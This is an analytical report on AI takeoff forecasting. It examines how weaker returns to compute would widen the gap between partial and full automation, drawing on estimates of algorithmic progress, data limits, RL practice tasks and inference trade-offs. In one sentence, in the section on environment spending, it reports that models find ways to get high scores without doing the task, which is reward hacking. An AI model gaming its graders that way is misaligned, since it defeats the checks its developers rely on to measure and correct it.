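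Kokotajlo suspects that horizons grew faster from 2024 because companies rapidly expanded reinforcement learning from a small base. They can't keep expanding it at that pace once it uses most of their training compute. If he is right, horizons will double more slowly because compute for reinforcement learning will grow more slowly, even if each tenfold increase in compute is as useful as before. The AI Futures Project's model already includes a separate forecast of slower compute growth, so a user who also lengthened the doubling time for this reason could count the slowdown twice.

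Flatter scaling would also slow progress after coding is automated, when progress in the model depends increasingly on AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. With the forecasters' median inputs, if better taste were the only source of progress, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. If each OOM improved taste only two thirds as much, each doubling would take almost 90% longer (calculated here from the model's equations). In 38% of the forecasters' simulations, each doubling is faster than the one before. With the weaker returns, that share would fall to somewhere between 17% and 38%.

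### The widths in common units

The table gives each model's gap in OOMs of effective compute. The last column shows the effect of returns falling evenly to two thirds across the whole gap. All the widths except Davidson's original estimate are calculated here from the published parameters.

| Model | Tasks and endpoints | Width (OOMs) | Width after the fall (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole economy** | | | |
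| Davidson | Cognitive tasks, 20% to 100% | 4 (plausible range 1 to 8) | 6 |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation in 20 years | Tasks people still do, 20% to 100% | 2.4 to 9.6, in compute to run tasks | 3.6 to 14.4 |
| Korinek and Suh, no most demanding task | 20% to 100% | no finite width | no finite width |
| *GATE*, default fraction of 0.55 | All tasks, 20% to 100% | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| **AI research** | | | |
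| METR (Kwa) | AI research tasks, 20% to 99% | 3.9 to 10.9 | 5.8 to 16.4 |
| AI Futures Project, using Kwa's 1/v of 2.5 | Coding tasks, 20% to 100% | 4.8 | 7.2 |

The percentages mean different things in different rows, even among the models of the whole economy. Davidson's curve starts from zero, GATE starts with 10% of tasks already automated, and Korinek and Suh start with 61%, because the models count different amounts of the automation from before modern AI. A forecaster who copied a width from one model into another without adjusting for this would unintentionally change the gap.

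The figures for AI research need further adjustment before they are applied to the whole economy. At the upper end of Davidson's guess, AI has already automated 40% of AI research by the time it can automate 20% of the economy. The relevant part of Kwa's curve then runs from 40% to 99%, which takes 5.4 OOMs at 1/v = 2.5, instead of the 6.5 needed when starting from 20%. Weaker returns would raise the 5.4 to 8.1. But AI research is likely to reach 99% before other work does, so even the adjusted figure leaves out any further increase needed before AI can do all other jobs.

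## When software carries more of the progress

Effective compute measures an algorithmic improvement by the increase in compute that would have produced the same gain. Davidson represents every kind of algorithmic progress this way, including methods that make AI more capable without saving any compute.

Under this definition, the same method can count as a larger improvement when returns to compute weaken. Suppose a method raises capability as much as a tenfold increase in compute used to. If returns fall to two thirds of their former level, matching the method takes 1.5 OOMs of compute, so it now counts as a 32-fold improvement. The gap between partial and full automation grows by half in OOMs, but some of the improvements that help developers cross it may grow by half too. In that case, the gap's width in OOMs overstates the delay.

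### Five years or six

At the past growth rates in Davidson's slides, 0.6 OOMs a year from compute and 0.4 from algorithms, developers cross a gap of 4 OOMs in 4 years. If returns fall to two thirds and compute keeps growing as before, the time needed to cross the new gap of 6 OOMs depends on the algorithms:

- If each year's improvements still multiply compute by the same factor, they still count for 0.4 OOMs. Effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year, and the crossing takes 6 years.
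- If each year's improvements still add the same capability, they now count for 0.4 ÷ (2/3) = 0.6 OOMs. Effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year, and the crossing takes 5 years.

More generally, let G be the original gap, r the fraction to which returns fall, and c and a the OOMs that compute and algorithms supplied each year before the fall. Then

years (same factor) = G ÷ [r × (c + a)]

years (same capability) = G ÷ (r × c + a).

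| Returns, as a share of their former level | Gap (OOMs) | Years if algorithms multiply compute by the same factor | Years if algorithms add the same capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two thirds | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Half | 8 | 8 | 5.7 |
| One third | 12 | 12 | 6.7 |

As returns to compute approach zero, the gap grows without limit. But the times in the last column never exceed 10 years, because algorithms alone would add enough capability to cross the original 4 OOMs at 0.4 OOMs a year.

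The two columns differ more when algorithms supply more of the progress. For the takeoff period itself, Davidson assumes in his slides that algorithms add 0.8 OOMs a year and that cheaper chips and higher spending add 0.5. Crossing a gap of 4 OOMs then takes 3.1 years. After returns fall, crossing the gap takes 4.6 years if algorithms still multiply compute by the same factor each year, but only 3.5 if they still add the same capability each year.

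There is a delay only if returns actually fall, not if they have always been weaker than forecasters thought. Suppose forecasters were right about the yearly gain in capability, which equaled 1 OOM of effective compute under the old estimate of returns, but compute supplied only 40% of it instead of 60%. Algorithms must then have supplied the other 60%, which is equivalent to 0.9 OOMs at the weaker returns. Together with the 0.6 OOMs from compute itself, that means effective compute has been growing by 1.5 OOMs a year, so crossing the 6-OOM gap takes 4 years, as originally forecast. Someone who corrects an old estimate of returns therefore has to correct the growth rate as well as the width of the gap.

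### Which improvements keep their value

Some improvements let developers do the same training with fewer operations. A better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, might reach the same prediction loss with half the compute. That would be equivalent to 0.3 OOMs of extra compute, however much capability the extra compute adds. If returns to compute fall, the optimizer adds less capability too, so the six-year figure applies.

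Other improvements change what a trained model can do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of instruction fine-tuning, which makes a model more useful without making its pretraining more efficient. It also cites an estimate by Ho and Berg that moving from conventional to reasoning models improved capability as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If a future technique added as much capability after returns had fallen to two thirds of their former level, it would be equivalent to a 32-fold increase. The five-year figure suits improvements of this kind.

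Many techniques probably belong partly in both groups. In reinforcement learning, a model must succeed at some tasks before it can learn from its successes. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports signs that reasoning training levels off at much lower performance in small models than in large ones. If this is because small models start out less capable, weaker returns to pretraining would also reduce what reasoning training can add. If half of the algorithmic progress in the example keeps its value in capability and the other half as a multiple of compute, the crossing takes about 5.5 years.

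### How fast algorithms have improved

Ho and colleagues, whose benchmark study supplied the Llama comparison, estimate algorithmic progress from the equation

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b.

k measures returns to compute, and b rises as algorithms improve. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). At the average values of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, it falls about sixfold a year. If k fell to two thirds of its value and b kept rising at the same rate, the same formula would give a 14-fold fall each year.

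Their results for the Llama families show how strongly the estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends on k. The slopes for LLaMA and LLaMA 2 imply that algorithms became 5 and 4 times as efficient each year, whereas the lower slope for LLaMA 3.1 implies the 20-fold rate mentioned earlier. Part of this difference comes from dividing Δb by a smaller k. The rest comes from a larger estimate of Δb, which rises from 0.30 with the LLaMA slope to 0.40 with the LLaMA 3.1 slope because more of the progress at the frontier must come from algorithms if less of it comes from compute.

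When Ho and colleagues instead fitted one slope to all models, their estimate of k rose to 0.22 and their estimate of algorithmic progress fell to 2.7-fold a year. Like other comparisons across generations of models, this method exaggerates returns to compute.

They also compared individual models directly, but those results were even more scattered. The yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, and the yearly gain in capability at a given amount of compute ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units. Such comparisons can be very unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that gain repeated every month, algorithms would become more than 200 million times as efficient in a year.

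An older study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. The table lists the main estimates. Their ranges aren't strictly comparable, because some are statistical intervals and others show how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Estimate | Measure of performance | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range | OOMs a year |
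|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Prediction of text | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 | 0.43 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Prediction loss, compared with an LSTM | 2.1-fold | 1.8 to 2.6 | 0.32 |
| Ho and colleagues, slopes within families | Combined benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 0.77 |
| Ho and colleagues, one slope for all models | Combined benchmarks | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 | 0.43 |
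| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 | 0.54 |

Davidson's figure of 0.4 OOMs of algorithmic progress a year is near the lower end of estimates. Replacing it with 0.77 shortens the crossing from partial to full automation to 2.9 years at the original returns to compute. If returns fall to two thirds of their original level, the crossing takes 4.4 years when algorithms multiply effective compute by the same factor each year as before. It takes 3.4 years when they add the same capability each year as before.

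Estimates based on prediction loss mostly capture savings in pretraining compute, so they fit the six-year calculation better. Estimates based on benchmarks and time horizons also capture gains from instruction training and reasoning, some of which should add as much capability even if returns to compute weaken. No published estimate separates these gains from savings in pretraining compute well enough to choose a figure between five and six years.

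### Gains that depend on scale

Both calculations assume that algorithms improve at the same rate whatever happens to compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested a related assumption, that an improvement is worth the same factor in a small training run as in a large one. They trained three kinds of small language model:

- a modern Transformer
- an older-style Transformer, with four later refinements removed
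- an LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced.

As compute grew, the two Transformers improved at almost the same rate. Their loss above the floor fell in inverse proportion to compute raised to the power 0.093 for the modern version and 0.089 for the older one. The refinements therefore gave a roughly constant advantage. The combined improvement in efficiency, including the gain from replacing the LSTM, was 7.9-fold, smaller than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

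The LSTM's exponent was only 0.067, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. On the fitted curves, the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, by this report's calculation.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that algorithms had become 3,360 times as efficient since 2012:

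- Replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer accounts for a factor of 352.
- The Chinchilla balance between model size and data accounts for 3.7. This gain also grows with scale at large budgets.
- All the improvements with a constant value account for only 2.6.

On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the progress came from the two changes whose value depends on compute. Much of what looked like a steady stream of new ideas may therefore have been two ideas used at ever larger scales.

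The choice of baseline matters as much as the scale. In one projection, the efficiency of a sequence of ever larger models grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays constant at twice that of ordinary Transformers. Fast past gains over an old design are therefore no evidence that algorithms will keep improving on today's designs.

If software gains depend on scale, slower growth in compute also slows software progress. Suppose returns have fallen to two thirds, algorithms multiply compute by the same factor as before, and investors respond by halving compute growth to 0.3 OOMs a year. If algorithms still contribute 0.4 OOMs a year, crossing 6 OOMs takes 8.6 years. If their contribution halves along with compute growth, crossing takes 12 years.

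Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which better algorithms raise capability only when there is enough training compute to use them. Even if AI researchers made a sudden leap in algorithms, most of the benefit would come only with larger training runs.

A design that gains more from scale can also counteract weaker returns. A given improvement in loss takes 28% fewer OOMs with the Transformer's exponent than with the LSTM's, which would shrink a gap of 6 OOMs to 4.3. Another design change that large would undo most of the fall in returns in the running example.

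The evidence has weaknesses. The largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the results at 10^16 FLOP fixed, their total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They acknowledge that better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the difference between the exponents.

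*Algorithmic progress in language models* reached the opposite conclusion, using statistical fits that attributed almost none of the progress to changes in scaling exponents. But compute and algorithms improved together over the period, so it is hard to separate a constant gain from one that grows with scale by fitting historical data. Ho and colleagues also wanted to test for scale-dependence, but had too few frontier models at sufficiently different amounts of compute. The controlled experiments are better evidence on this question, although they provide little evidence about the techniques behind most progress since 2024.

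Forethought thinks the dependence on scale may be even stronger. Gundlach and colleagues assign a constant twofold gain to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Two later studies that Forethought cites put the gain at 7-fold and 20-fold for large training runs, and both found that it grows with compute. Some data-filtering methods, however, may help small models but not large ones.

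According to Forethought, holding compute at 10^18 FLOP would have lengthened the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency from about 7 months to about 13. Even the slower rate depends almost entirely on the arrival of the Transformer. But past progress may not predict future progress well, because each new scale of compute could make different algorithms worth finding. Forethought therefore thinks scale-dependence could lower or raise estimates of future progress at constant compute.

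### Capability and efficiency as separate limits

Effective compute also combines two benefits that affect automated research differently. Tadepalli (2026) separates them in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. *Capability* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and *efficiency* is how much research AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. Getting better at a task AI can already perform therefore counts as a gain in efficiency.

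Tadepalli asks when software progress would start to sustain its own acceleration. AI would have to both become more efficient and take on new tasks quickly enough. If it takes on new tasks too slowly, the tasks that only people can do slow everything else down. If it becomes more efficient too slowly, the same chips have to cover more and more work.

Each condition compares one kind of progress with the growth of research effort:

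efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort

capability returns = (k × s × growth of time horizon) ÷ [(1 − σ) × growth of research effort].

In this formula, k describes how research work is spread across tasks of different lengths, s is the share of time-horizon growth that comes from software, and σ measures how easily more of one research task makes up for less of another. Both returns must exceed 1, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research must more than double both the supply of AI labour and the most research that people could do with unlimited AI help.

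For the capability returns, Tadepalli uses METR's finding that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023 and attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the lengths of 96 of METR's tasks, Tadepalli estimates a k of 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Research staff at leading labs grew about 2.4-fold a year, and AI became about 2.5 times as efficient. The table gives the results, including those from 200,000 random draws of the inputs.

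| | Baseline | Median draw | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |

The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, that both returns exceed 1, holds in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli cautions that this figure isn't the probability of such an acceleration, because the inputs are too noisy and come from past rather than current AI development. The finding that efficiency is the tighter limit is more robust, since it holds in 80% of the draws.

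Capability returns would become the tighter limit only if they fell to about 31% of the baseline estimate, from 3.45 to 1.07 (calculated here). Using the median draws, they would have to fall to about 53% of their median value. If weaker returns to compute cut capability returns by a third, they would still be 2.3 on the baseline figures and 1.3 on the medians. So in this model, a moderate fall in capability returns doesn't by itself prevent a self-sustaining acceleration.

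Capability returns might not fall, because the formula uses only the part of time-horizon growth that comes from software. If algorithms keep adding the same amount of capability each year, that part stays the same when returns to training compute weaken. If returns to training compute have always been weaker than people thought, software's share of past growth was larger than 46%, and the estimate of capability returns should go up.

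Crediting algorithms with more orders of magnitude of progress doesn't reduce the compute needed to run AI, so a forecaster shouldn't use the higher number as an estimate of efficiency. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the fall in compute needed to run AI at a fixed score on a science benchmark. But one sixth goes to the pretraining estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, and raising that estimate by half to reflect weaker returns to compute would wrongly increase the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.16.

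Scale-dependence could have a much larger effect. Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements with the same value at every scale amount to only 9% a year. Tadepalli gives this rate a weight of one sixth in the pooled estimate. Used alone, it would put efficiency returns at about 0.1, far too low for a self-sustaining acceleration. But it is a poor replacement for the pooled estimate because it measures training efficiency rather than running costs.

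"Compute" in this model means only the compute that runs AI researchers. Tadepalli leaves out training compute and experimental compute, and says the model can't show whether a shortage of either would prevent an acceleration. So we can't use the 49% figure to determine whether software could make up for weaker returns to training compute.

### Whether software can fill the shortfall

If compute for experiments is the main constraint on software research, additional AI researchers would produce more ideas than anyone could test. Davidson's slides list this as a reason software progress might stay slow even after full automation.

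The best evidence on how easily research labour can replace compute is a 2025 study by Whitfill and Wu, cited by Tadepalli, but its two estimates are very different. When Whitfill and Wu counted all research compute, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so laboratories could replace much of the compute with more researchers. When they counted only experiments close to the size of the largest models, the elasticity was about zero. This would mean that labour and compute are needed in fixed proportions, and that adding researchers without adding compute achieves almost nothing.

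Counting experimental compute as a research input makes a self-sustaining acceleration less likely, even if research doesn't require inputs in fixed proportions. Tadepalli reports that research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year when this compute is counted, instead of 2.4-fold. The same efficiency gain therefore took more effort, which lowers efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80 (calculated here).

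Whether small experiments are enough depends partly on how algorithms scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm whose value grows with compute may look unimpressive in a small test, so limited compute could keep researchers from discovering it as well as from using it. Forethought also argues that large experiments make such algorithms easier to recognise. The evidence that algorithms' value depends on scale therefore somewhat supports the estimate near zero.

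This disagreement matters most if weaker returns discourage investment. As long as compute keeps growing by 0.6 OOMs a year, developers can also run more experiments, and crossing the gap in five years remains possible. If compute growth halves but algorithms still add the same capability each year, crossing the 6 OOMs takes 6.7 years. If software progress also halves because developers have too little compute for experiments, it takes 10 years.

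## Data, training environments and inference compute

The Full Takeoff Model leaves out training data and training environments. Davidson therefore suggests that a fuller framework might use a "FLOP-data gap", which developers could cross with more compute, more or better data and environments, or both.

Leaving data out could make Davidson's takeoff estimate too short or too long. If good data takes years to gather, developers will have to wait for it however many chips they own. If they can produce it quickly, they may cross the gap sooner than the compute figures imply. Davidson expects investment and automation to increase the supply of data, as they do for compute. But when he wrote, high-quality data, unlike compute and algorithms, had no record of doubling every one to three years.

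Compute still works as the unit if developers can make up for missing data with a larger model or more training. It also works if data grows in step with compute, because each OOM of compute then comes with a known amount of data. It stops working when a task needs examples that nobody has recorded and that extra compute can't replace. The distance to automating that task is then the data developers still have to collect, measured by how much collecting it costs and how long it takes.

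### How much text a wider gap needs

In pretraining, data has mostly grown along with compute. The Chinchilla rule calls for about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per model parameter. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, argues that newer models need many more. Meta found that about 40 tokens per parameter was best for its largest Llama 3 model. Mixture-of-experts models need about three times as many tokens per active parameter (120) if they use an eighth of the network at a time, and six times as many (240) if they use a thirty-second.

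Training takes about 6 FLOP for each parameter and token, so

tokens needed = √(tokens per parameter × training FLOP ÷ 6).

Nesov thought a training run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP was possible in 2026. At 240 tokens per parameter, such a run would need 400 trillion tokens. One estimate, covering the years up to 2023, found that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before filtering. Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout were trained on 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens, according to their developers.

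Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Nesov cites a 2023 study in which five passes over a dataset worked nearly as well as five times as much new text, and up to 15 passes still helped somewhat. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens would supply half of what the 2026 run needs. A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 or 2029 would need 1,400 trillion tokens, or 14 passes over 100 trillion. Nesov doubts so many passes would work well.

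Since the tokens needed grow with the square root of compute, each OOM of physical compute takes about 3.2 times as much text. If algorithms supply half of the OOMs in the gap and need no extra text, crossing 4 OOMs takes 10 times as much text and crossing 6 takes 32 times as much (calculated here). Starting from 400 trillion tokens, the smaller gap would require 4,000 trillion tokens and the larger about 13,000 trillion. On these ratios, natural text would run out partway across either gap, and flatter scaling would roughly triple the shortage.

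The ratios may not hold for larger datasets. A commenter on Nesov's post pointed out that the study of repeated text used datasets of less than a trillion tokens. Much larger datasets may already contain the same facts many times in different words, which would make repeating them less useful. But developers can choose designs that need less text, or train on video and on text written by other models. OpenAI's pretraining loss also fell faster in 2026 than before, so a lack of text had not stopped progress by then.

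New training methods could reduce the need for data much further. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* describes Core Automation, a company that aims to build models that need a hundredth as much data. At that rate, Nesov's run for 2028 would need only 14 trillion tokens, less than developers already have. This is still a goal, and the company is raising money to pursue it. A second company, Flapping Airplanes, estimates that current models learn from 100,000 to a million times as much data as people do, which suggests that training methods could improve a lot.

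### Practice tasks and how far they carry over

Few texts fully record how someone files a company's expenses or runs a project, so developers teach such work with reinforcement learning in simulated environments. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, and a task might be to build a table of revenue by region. An automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in the successful ones.

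If each kind of work needed its own practice tasks, the cost of automating everything would depend on how many kinds there are and how far training on one carries over to others:

cost = (K ÷ m) × n × (b + c).

K is the number of kinds of work still to be automated, m is how many of them one set of practice tasks covers, n is the number of tasks in a set, b is the price of building a task, and c is the cost of the compute used to train on it.

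Two of these inputs have published estimates. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people at AI laboratories and companies that build environments, found that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that one training run uses $480 of compute on a task if the model makes 64 attempts, each attempt uses 500,000 tokens, and a million tokens cost $15. Five runs would use $2,400. Mechanize sells environments and uses the estimate to argue that laboratories should pay more for them, but readers can easily redo the arithmetic with other assumptions.

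The table assumes that 10,000 kinds of work remain, each set contains 1,000 tasks, and each task costs $1,000 to build. It also assumes that the industry spends $1 billion on building tasks in the first year and doubles its spending every year. The number of kinds of work and the number of tasks per set are invented for illustration.

| One set of tasks covers | Tasks needed | Cost to build | Cost of compute | Years to build |
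|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kinds of work | 100,000 | $0.1 billion | $0.24 billion | 0.1 |
| 10 kinds | 1 million | $1 billion | $2.4 billion | 1 |
| 1 kind | 10 million | $10 billion | $24 billion | 3.4 |
| A hundredth of a kind | 1 billion | $1 trillion | $2.4 trillion | 10 |

In the last row, training at one firm barely helps at another, so each kind of work needs a hundred sets. The cost varies by a factor of 10,000, but the time varies only from about a month to ten years because spending grows quickly. In the ten-year case, the industry would have to spend about $500 billion in the final year, which is hard to imagine unless AI is already bringing in a great deal of money.

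Weaker returns to pretraining have little effect in this example. Suppose better base models generalize further from their training, so that each OOM of pretraining compute doubles m, the number of kinds of work that each set of practice tasks covers. Raising m from one to ten then takes 3.3 more OOMs. GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain, so this would cost about $400 billion at constant prices and save $31 billion on practice tasks and the compute for them. If returns fall to two thirds of that level, it would take 5 OOMs and cost $20 trillion. Developers would buy the practice tasks in both cases, so the fall in returns wouldn't delay them. A gap of 6 OOMs in training compute would then greatly overstate the remaining distance to full automation.

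Current spending on environments is uncertain. Barber and Denain cite a report that in September 2025 Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. The venture investor Wing VC, in *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, puts Anthropic's actual spending in the tens of millions of dollars a year and expects it to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites at about $20,000 each, which comes to less than $20 million. If the industry's first-year spending on tasks were $250 million instead of $1 billion, the time in the third row of the table would be about two years longer.

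Even $1 billion is small beside the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2026. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried more about quality than money. Models find ways to get a high score without doing the task, so builders must test and repair each grader many times. Managing the experts who write the tasks is also difficult, and one founder said the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while growing. Spending might therefore double every year without doubling the supply of useful tasks.

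The published evidence on whether training in one area improves a model in others comes mostly from people in the industry. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but carry over less well to other abilities. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, quotes a product manager at the data company Scale AI who sees proof of "some amount of generalization" but also "fundamental limitations". He also sees models diverging, as some laboratories concentrate on coding and others on office work. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, reinforcement learning often improves a model in only one domain, so developers buy environments for many programs and fields.

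This evidence favours a low m, but companies that sell practice tasks gain if customers believe that each kind of work needs its own tasks. Laboratories' purchases are somewhat better evidence, since laboratories would have little reason to pay for so many environments if a few were enough. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that it had tested six models on its own staff's work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. Training may carry over poorly to unfamiliar work, though the models could have failed for other reasons. A better test would be to train a model on some kinds of work and measure how much it improves at kinds it wasn't trained on.

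### Reinforcement learning as a second scaling curve

Pretraining and reinforcement learning both use training compute, but an extra OOM of compute may add more capability in one than in the other. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates the returns to reinforcement learning from OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models. He compares these returns with the returns to *inference compute*, the compute a finished model uses when it works on a problem.

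OpenAI's charts for o1 show that accuracy on a mathematics contest rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning needs about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same improvement, so matching a 100-fold increase in inference compute takes a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

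Scaling up reinforcement learning was still worthwhile despite such poor returns, because developers started with very little of it. The table shows how much each tenfold increase adds to total training compute if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pretraining compute. The last column assumes that each tenfold increase adds the same capability. All figures were calculated for this report.

| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining compute | Rise in total training compute | Capability gained per OOM of total training compute |
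|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09-fold | 100 (baseline) |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8-fold | 14 |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5-fold | 5 |

Returns measured against total training compute fall to a twentieth of their starting level, even though the curve for reinforcement learning stays straight. A forecaster who put that fall into the conversion formula would widen a gap of 4 OOMs to 80 OOMs. The early gains, which take little compute, can mislead in the other direction by making total training compute look far more productive than it will be later. Returns to pretraining and to reinforcement learning therefore need separate estimates.

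Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's figure rests on little evidence. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its o1 charts, and each slope comes from a few data points. The slope also depends on the training method. In a study at much smaller scale, performance improved more than twice as fast with compute under one method as under another. If methods since o1 have doubled the slope, reinforcement learning would need only about 100 times as much compute, instead of 10,000 times, to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute.

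Epoch AI thinks much of the progress since o1 has probably come from better and more varied practice tasks. If so, the returns to compute depend partly on data. Barber and Denain explain that a model learns nothing from comparing its attempts at a task if it always fails or always succeeds. Interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached about 70%. As a model improves, more of its practice tasks become too easy to learn from, and without a supply of harder ones, more compute achieves little.

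Nesov raised a different doubt in 2025, that reinforcement learning might mostly bring out abilities the base model already has. He cited a study that gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. If that pattern held for longer training, pretraining would limit what reinforcement learning could add, and weaker returns to pretraining would lower that limit.

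Later evidence makes a low ceiling less likely. Epoch AI says reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks, including many of METR's, that they could not have done before with any amount of inference compute. ChinaTalk attributes the improvement from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 entirely to post-training on the same base model. A ceiling may still exist, but laboratories kept finding large gains well after Nesov wrote.

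### Replacing training compute with thinking time

Ord expects most further gains from this kind of training to come from models that reason for longer, which takes more compute every time a model is used. Davidson had already allowed for trading training compute against inference compute. He cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger.

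Under the Chinchilla rule, a model 30 times larger takes about 900 times as much compute to train. The smaller model, however, uses about a thirtieth as much compute to run, so generating 100 solutions with it takes only about three times as much compute as generating one with the larger model (calculated here). But the method depends on recognising the best solution, which is much easier in mathematics than in, say, choosing a business strategy.

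Davidson thinks that letting AI think for longer could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, and possibly more. In his model, this brings the best-guess date forward by about five years. If weaker returns to compute widen the gap between partial and full automation, the effect of longer thinking on that gap depends on whether the value of thinking time also falls. The table assumes that the saving applies only to 100% AI.

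| Case | Gap without the trade (OOMs) | Gap with the trade (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| Original returns to training compute | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Returns fall to two thirds, and thinking time replaces as many OOMs as before | 6 | 3 to 5 |
| Returns fall to two thirds, and thinking time adds as much capability as before | 6 | 1.5 to 4.5 |

In the last row, thinking time replaces more OOMs of training because each one adds less capability. If a weaker model also makes worse use of its thinking time, the middle row is the better estimate. If longer thinking reduces the training needed for 20% AI and 100% AI by the same number of OOMs, both milestones come sooner but the gap stays at 4 or 6 OOMs.

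### When AI can do the work but not at the scale needed

Longer thinking uses chips that could otherwise run more copies of the AI. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, by the time developers can train AI with 10^36 FLOP, the world has enough compute to run about 10 trillion copies. In one of his examples, developers train a smaller system with only 10^34 FLOP, when the world has enough compute to run 100 billion copies of the full system. If the smaller system needs 100 times as much inference compute to do the same work, using all that compute to run it would produce as much work as 1 billion copies of the full system.

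This example trades one OOM of inference for each OOM of training. Elsewhere, Davidson suggests that a training run 10 times smaller might need 100 times the thinking time. The table extends his example to both rates, with figures calculated for this report.

| Training compute saved | Full-system copies the world could run | Equivalent copies if each OOM saved costs 10 times the inference | Equivalent copies if each OOM saved costs 100 times the inference |
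|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 1 trillion | 100 billion | 10 billion |
| 2 OOMs | 100 billion | 1 billion | 10 million |
| 3 OOMs | 10 billion | 10 million | 10,000 |

Saving 1 OOM leaves more than enough copies to replace the world's few billion workers, but saving 3 OOMs leaves at most 10 million. AI could then perform every cognitive task, but there would be too few copies to automate most of the work. Takeoff time, which Davidson measures by what AI can automate, would then depend on growth in inference capacity as well as on training compute.

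A shortage of AI copies would affect AI research much less than most other work. Davidson estimated that tens of thousands of people work on software for the most advanced AI, so even 10,000 copies would be a large addition, and 10 million would far outnumber them. Laboratories could therefore automate their own research while AI was still too scarce for most other work, and the feedback from that automation could start early.

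The price of a task matters too, because Davidson counts a task as one AI can readily perform only if firms would profit from using it. In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, using the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000. If a programmer would do it for $20,000, the task doesn't yet count. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, so AI would match the programmer's price in five to seven months. If AI started out 1,000 times too expensive, it would take 3 to 4.3 years (calculated here).

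Epoch AI's example of falling costs comes from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Costs may fall more slowly for real work, because the small models that make AI cheap tend to do better on benchmarks than on unfamiliar tasks.

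Evidence from 2026 suggests that more capable models don't necessarily take longer on each task. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task in simulations, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. These figures measure time, so they don't show whether each task also became cheaper.

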